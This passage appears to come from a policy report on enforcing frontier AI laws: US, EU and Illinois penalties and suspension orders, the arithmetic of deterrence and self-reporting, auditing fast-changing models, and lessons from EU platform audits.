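| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
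| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the case, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |

A final order requires a written finding and the facts that support it. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. If the Secretary doesn't issue a final order in time, the Secretary can issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts.

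No court could review a provisional order before a final order replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose the use of its main model for 45 days with only a hearing before the Secretary who issued the order or an officer the Secretary chose. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at that hearing, but an independent hearing officer would make it fairer with little delay.

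After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. The court could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and either side could appeal within 30 days.

Unless it stated otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

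Section 8 would also be the only legal basis for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans but leave the government without a backup if a court struck the section down.

These powers could still change. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Her party will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

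### The European route

The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and request changes without opening formal proceedings. It opens them when it is considering a fine.

Under the European Commission's July regulation, interim measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can impose them only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. The US Commerce Secretary would need to show only the danger, not a violation. The regulation sets no maximum duration for interim measures and no timetable for a hearing.

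Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission a slower route that does not always require a violation. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request safeguards when an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address the risk, such as monthly tests of a repaired classifier, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

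Commitments can fix a problem faster than a contested case, but the public may never learn whether the developer broke the law. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the measures it requested prove ineffective or the model's risks change significantly. This is useful when a developer keeps updating the model.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for breaking the Act, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to answer an information request properly. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so it can fine a careless developer without proving that anyone lied. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the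 fine.

The five-year limit on imposing a fine starts when the violation ends. If a developer stopped breaking the rules on 28 June 2026, the Commission would have until June 2031 to impose a fine. An information request in February 2027 would restart the five years and move the deadline to February 2032. Further requests could extend the period, but not past June 2036 unless a court case had paused it. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

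By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines under these rules and had not yet opened the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg reported it was planning. Whether the Act covers models in testing is disputed. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act does not cover them, but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. The companies could challenge this interpretation in court.

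### Illinois and the Federal Trade Commission

The Illinois Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Morrison Foerster lists failures to publish or report, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework as grounds for these penalties. A developer that operates without the required disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day. Private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois act. New York also allows $3 million for repeat violations, but California does not, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

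The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without any AI law, because it can sue companies over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source saying the FTC also planned to seek testimony from top executives.

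Asking for marketing material along with incident records lets the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. An auditor who finds that a published safety claim is false could refer it to the FTC today. The agency's main weakness is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. The FTC had announced no case against OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents by early December 2026.

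### What one developer might pay

Suppose a developer with $20 billion of annual turnover runs its main model for 90 days without a safeguard that its framework requires.

| Law | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of $20 billion | $600 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | One violation × 90 days × $1 million | $90 million |
| Illinois, from 2028 | One first violation | $1 million |

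The American bill's penalty would take 600 days to match the European one, although prosecutors could reach that amount sooner by proving several violations at once. The daily penalty takes a much larger share of a smaller company's revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $90 million is 18 per cent, compared with 0.45 per cent for the larger developer.

Whether these amounts deter a developer depends on how much it gains from the violation and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose the larger developer skips the safeguard and earns an extra $400 million by releasing its model three weeks early. With a one in four chance of the maximum European fine of $600 million, the expected cost is $150 million, so the violation is still profitable. It would become unprofitable only if the chance exceeded two in three. The American penalty of $90 million would not deter the developer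 even if it were certain.

Regulators also seldom impose the maximum fine. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information when it bought WhatsApp, less than half of what the law allowed.

Orders to stop using a model are a much stronger threat than fines. If the larger developer earned all its revenue from one model, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $2.5 billion in sales. But a regulator can reasonably use a suspension only against a serious danger, so fines still have to deter false declarations and missing records. This arithmetic leaves out executives' worries about their reputations and prison.

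### Whether heavy penalties discourage disclosure

A developer that discovers its own violation has to decide whether to report it. Daily penalties encourage it to fix the problem quickly, but they also build up before anyone notices the violation. Anthropic's disclosed classifier gap lasted eleven months, and at $1 million a day, a violation of that length could cost about $330 million. If the company thought a regulator had only a 20 per cent chance of finding it, the expected cost of staying silent would be $66 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the regulator reduced the penalty by more than 80 per cent.

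The FRONTIER Act's penalty clauses do not promise a lower penalty to a developer that reports its own violation. Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of a violation and any commitments the developer has made, but it does not set a reduction for self-reporting either.

American aviation offers a better model. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA within ten days can normally avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The IRS also treats tax evaders more leniently if they come forward before an investigation starts, which stops people from waiting to confess until they are about to get caught.

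An AI regulator could combine these rules by capping the penalty for an unintentional violation at 10 per cent of the usual maximum if the developer reported it within ten days of discovering it and before learning of any audit. The developer with the 90-day violation would then owe at most $9 million if it reported the violation, compared with an expected $18 million if it hid the violation and had a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Deliberate concealment should carry the full penalty and a referral to investigators.

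## Auditing models that change between audits

Audit findings and any resulting penalties concern the models a developer had at the time of the audit, but developers replace their models more often than the proposed laws would require audits or reports. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would require a compliance audit once a year, and the licensed IVOs in the federal bill would report at least every six months.

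Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of what models can do. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on this index has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and that the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. An annual audit report has to stay useful for more than seven times as long. Capabilities also change between audits. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3, released seven months apart, differ by about 10 points.

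### One report, several models

A model stays on sale after a rival overtakes it, so one company's releases test an audit schedule better than changes in which company leads. Anthropic's 2026 releases, for example, could be compared with two hypothetical schedules. In the first, an auditor covers the year to 30 June and the company publishes the report on 30 September. In the second, an auditor reports every six months, with the same three-month delay.

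| Model | Available by | Successor available by | First annual report to describe it | First six-monthly report to describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 24 July at the latest | 30 September 2026, at least 68 days after its successor | The same day |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 1 September | 30 September 2026, 29 days after | The same day |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 22 September | 30 September 2027, 373 days after | 31 March 2027, 190 days after |
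| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | None by 30 September | 30 September 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | None by 30 September | 30 September 2027 | 31 March 2027 |

The September dates come from 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The June date is the date of Anthropic's safety document for Fable 5, and the July date is the date of the ARC Prize Foundation's test results for Opus 5. The table omits some of Anthropic's other releases.

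On 30 September 2026, neither report would cover the newest model in either line. Reporting twice as often would produce the first account of Opus 5 six months sooner, but still half a year after Opus 5.5. Even a quarterly report with the same delay would be 100 days late. Shortening the delay therefore matters as much as reporting more often.

An old audit report can still be useful, since findings about a developer's procedures last longer than findings about a model. For example, a finding about how the developer protects its model weights could still be true three releases later.

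### Four remedies

Brundage and colleagues recommend matching each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor what changes daily. They would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw the conclusion when those conditions fail. The costs below use the paper's estimates for audits at its different assurance levels.

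| Remedy | Rough cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the organisation's controls | $1 million or more for each deep audit | A dangerous model that passes through a well-run process |
| Review after defined changes | $300,000 to $600,000 for each limited review | Changes that nobody reports or that fall outside the definition |
| Monitor continuously | Little for tests of a public service; several million dollars a year for full access | Models used only inside the company, and special treatment of the monitor's accounts |
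| Put an expiry date on conclusions | Almost nothing to write, but each renewal needs new work | Changes before the date |

Frequent releases help an auditor of controls, because each one is another chance to check whether the developer followed its own rules. If a developer skips a required test in one release out of five, an auditor who checks ten releases has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one lapse. This remedy takes the least work per release, because the auditor does not have to test every model.

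Continuous monitoring can catch a change that a yearly visit would miss. In the earlier invented case, a developer loosened its classifier for biological requests a week after the test. An auditor's software could send 200 such requests a day. On average, about one a day would get through at the original block rate of 99.5 per cent, and about six if the rate fell to 97 per cent. An alarm that went off when five or more got through in a day would give a false alarm about once in nine months, and would have a 92 per cent chance of catching the change within two days. The auditor would have to keep varying the requests, or the developer could train the classifier on them.

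An expiry date sets a point after which readers should no longer rely on a conclusion. The time until expiry should depend on how often something important changes. Suppose a developer releases a model every seven weeks on average, and each release has a one in five chance of overturning a particular finding. The average wait for a release that overturns it is 245 days. The chance that the finding still holds after t days is roughly e^(−t/245), or 48 per cent after six months and 23 per cent after a year. If every release would overturn it, the finding has about an even chance of lasting 34 days. One report may therefore need several expiry dates. Its governance findings might expire after a year, and its test results when the tested version is replaced.

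These remedies work best together, because expiry dates cover gradual changes that don't trigger a review, while triggered reviews cover sudden changes before the expiry date. If a regulator could add only one of them to an annual audit of controls, it should probably choose triggered reviews, because an old conclusion is most likely to be wrong after a new model or a serious incident.

### Choosing the triggers

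Legislators have to decide which changes should prompt a review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, treats a compute threshold as only a first screen. She would add tests for dangerous capabilities, detection of important changes after training, how the developer releases the model, how many people it reaches, and incident reports. She also warns that important capabilities increasingly come from several models working together. A trigger based on individual models would miss those capabilities.

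The ad hoc assessments in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, are a form of triggered review. The Under Secretary of Commerce could order an assessment of a very large developer to check earlier findings and corrective action, or to monitor "significant changes in risk". The bill gives two examples of such changes, a critical safety incident and a substantial modification to the developer's model, system or operations.

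The bill's definition of a substantial modification covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This is awkward because someone may have to assess the change to find out whether it requires a new assessment. The definition also does not clearly cover a developer that retrains a model but offers it to customers in the same way. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write more precise criteria.

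The Under Secretary could still order a review of the retrained model, since the power extends to any significant change in risk, but might not know about the change. Developers would have to publish a transparency report for a new model or a substantial modification, so a change outside that definition might never appear in one. The IVO might notice it first, and the bill would require a supplemental report if the change invalidated an earlier clean finding. Access to the developer's log of model changes would help officials choose what to review.

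The bill also sets no deadline for completing an ad hoc assessment. Even if the Under Secretary orders one the day after a release, the report could arrive after the next release. The Under Secretary could set a date in each order, but a default of, say, 30 days would avoid negotiating the date every time.

### How Europe's platform audits have worked

The EU has three years of experience with yearly audits of companies that change their products constantly. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, puts the heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). These services must assess the risks they pose to society and hire an independent auditor at least once a year. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will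 need these audits too.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The reports appeared in late 2024 and covered 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, compiled the results below in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

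| Result | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive overall opinion, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Obligations judged positive | 72 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Obligations judged positive with comments | 17 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Obligations judged negative | 11 per cent | 6 per cent |

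Auditors approved most of what they checked, but most services still failed overall because failing a few obligations was usually enough for a negative opinion. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 services in the first round, a total that probably includes the two services that received no overall opinion.

KPMG describes the second round as a steady improvement, but the three percentages for obligations add up to 100, so they seem to leave out obligations on which auditors declined to give a conclusion. The figures would then improve if one auditor gave a negative conclusion and the next year's auditor declined to judge the same obligation, even if the platform had changed nothing.

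Something like this happened at X. FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the DSA's systemic risk duties, which are the DSA duties most like a frontier developer's. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

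BDO was following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. In the first round, auditors had declined for the same reason to judge whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok met their systemic-risk duties. The concern is understandable, but it leads auditors to give no conclusion where a regulator suspects a problem. They could instead give a conclusion based on the evidence they have and state that the Commission may have more. Albert reports that the Commission had not formally addressed the practice by December 2025.

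Auditors also treated investigations differently. In the second round, X received no negative conclusion on any obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of the investigations into them. The overall results therefore reflect differences between auditors more than differences between companies.

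Researchers' main complaint is that auditors checked paperwork instead of risk. Albert found that auditors mostly looked at whether platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to a measure against it. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some compliance benchmarks came from the platforms. Readers also struggled to tell what auditors had tested and how. In its study of the first round, KPMG found that reports on systemic risk ranged from very short to very long, and that the audits of X and Wikimedia did not use the same assurance standard as the others.

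The DSA audits handled change particularly badly. The DSA requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. At AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do one. They did not say whether any specific launch should have had one. That would have required them to decide what counts as critical. AI auditors will face the same difficulty if the law requires them to look for substantial modifications without giving a usable definition.

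The audits have had little visible effect on enforcement. By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 information requests and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, one with a fine and two with binding commitments. KPMG links the investigations to answers to the requests, not to audit opinions. The Commission based the fine, €120 million for X's breaches of transparency rules, on its own findings, although an audit can add to the evidence around a case.

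In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. Temu had published no audit report by December 2025. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes later draft findings that Temu often failed to check the product test reports it demanded from sellers. An auditor who confirmed only that Temu had a rule on test reports would have missed this. Fakti.bg's *EC* reports that on 26 October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix some of the violations within four months, on condition that an independent auditor examine the work. That auditor can check specific commitments against a deadline, which is easier than giving an opinion on systemic risk in general.

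Companies began publishing a third round of DSA risk reports in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found the documents so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them. The Commission opened its own evaluation of the DSA on 4 December and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*. The article does not list the audits among its topics.

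### When practice from another sector transfers

An audit method transfers most easily between sectors that share certain features. Auditors need settled criteria, or two auditors will judge the same facts differently, as they did with X and Facebook. They also need an object that stays the same long enough to examine, and records that are kept until the audit. A large number of comparable firms also helps. A tax authority can compare a restaurant's declared profits with those of thousands of others and visit the outliers, but no regulator can do that with five frontier developers.

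In the table, 2 means frontier AI largely has the feature, 1 means it partly has it, and 0 means it mostly lacks it. The scores are judgements and differ for the two kinds of declaration.

| Feature | Compute declarations | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Settled criteria | 1: the thresholds are fixed, but the counting rules differ | 0: developers write many of their own criteria, and test methods are still changing |
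| Stable object | 2: a finished training run does not change | 0: models, filters and tools change within weeks |
| Durable records | 1: detailed logs exist, but companies may delete them | 1: test results and approvals survive, but the conditions of a test may be hard to recreate |
| Many comparable firms | 0 | 0 |

A compute auditor can therefore borrow much from tax and nuclear inspectors, starting with comparing independent records. A safety auditor cannot simply copy a financial audit, and although reviews of medicines and reactor designs are closer in subject, those products stay fixed during the review, whereas a model may change. Freezing a version of a model would raise the score for stability, but only for that version.

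Rules about auditors transfer between sectors much more easily than testing methods do, because auditors' dependence on fees works the same way in any sector. Europe's experience with X is a warning that a company could replace a critical auditor while the questions that auditor had raised remained open. A frontier AI law could require the old auditor to give its unredacted report to the new auditor, and the new auditor to explain every earlier finding it dropped.

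### Whether audits have come too early

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, gives a more careful version of the industry's objection that audits lack standards. Reviewing OpenAI's proposal for a federal law that included annual audits, she argues that if Congress overrode state laws before regulators had agreed-upon tests, qualified assessors and definitions of terms such as "severe risk", the state rules would end before the federal ones could work. She compares this to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after it passed, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

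Supporters reply that auditors will develop the standards by doing the work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification organisations (IVOs), praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing one testing method in law. Competing IVOs could improve their methods, and the threat of losing their licences would discourage them from using tests that no longer suited the models.

Experience with the DSA supports part of this reply. In the second round, most auditors added a table of results for each obligation, and KPMG found that platforms had set up general frameworks for assessing risk. Practice improved the format and the paperwork but did not settle what an adequate assessment of systemic risk contains, and after two rounds KPMG still calls for more guidance on those duties. Competition could even lower standards if developers choose the most lenient IVO, unless the threat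 of losing a licence is real.

Waiting for mature standards would also mean waiting for evidence about which tests work. A reasonable compromise is to start with questions auditors can already answer, such as whether a developer followed its release procedure or left out a training run. Regulators could treat early findings on whether a model is safe enough as provisional, publish the methods behind them, and revise the criteria yearly. Khan's warning still applies to laws that would remove existing rules first.

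### Who would do the work

The volume of work depends on what the auditor examines. Khan points out that governments use private assessors when they have too many products to inspect themselves, as the United States does with cloud services for its agencies. She thinks that with about five frontier developers, government staff might be quicker to organise and easier to keep independent than private assessors. Her argument is persuasive for audits of organisations, since two reports a year on each of five companies would total only ten.

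Auditing every model is a larger job. If each of the five developers released a model every seven weeks, there would be about 37 a year. At Brundage and colleagues' price for a limited audit, auditing them all would cost $11 million to $22 million a year. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests models, which could cover this. If each audit took five people six weeks, 25 people could do the work. But each audit would then take nearly as long as the seven weeks between a developer's releases, and five people may be too few. Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team.

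Existing bodies also have other duties. The EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025 and began adding 38 more this year, but many of its staff promote AI or fund research instead of supervising companies. Even if all of them supervised companies, there would be only about five for each of the more than 30 companies that received its information requests in August. The UK's AI Security Institute had roughly £66 million a year in 2025, which also has to pay for its research. METR is much smaller, and received about $17 million from one large grant in 2024. More money would not solve the staffing problem quickly, because these bodies compete with AI companies for the same experts and usually cannot match their pay. Hiring people from the companies also raises the question of independence again.

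A regulator without enough staff will miss deadlines, so the law should say what happens then. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if the government had not finished its evaluation in time. Khan objects that this would weaken the check most when evaluators were busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. De Mooy, writing about the voluntary reviews of up to 30 days that President Trump ordered in June 2026, prefers release at the end of a fixed period, because otherwise officials could hold a model back indefinitely without giving a reason. A single two-week extension would largely address both concerns, provided that officials then had to allow the release or use a specific legal power to stop it.
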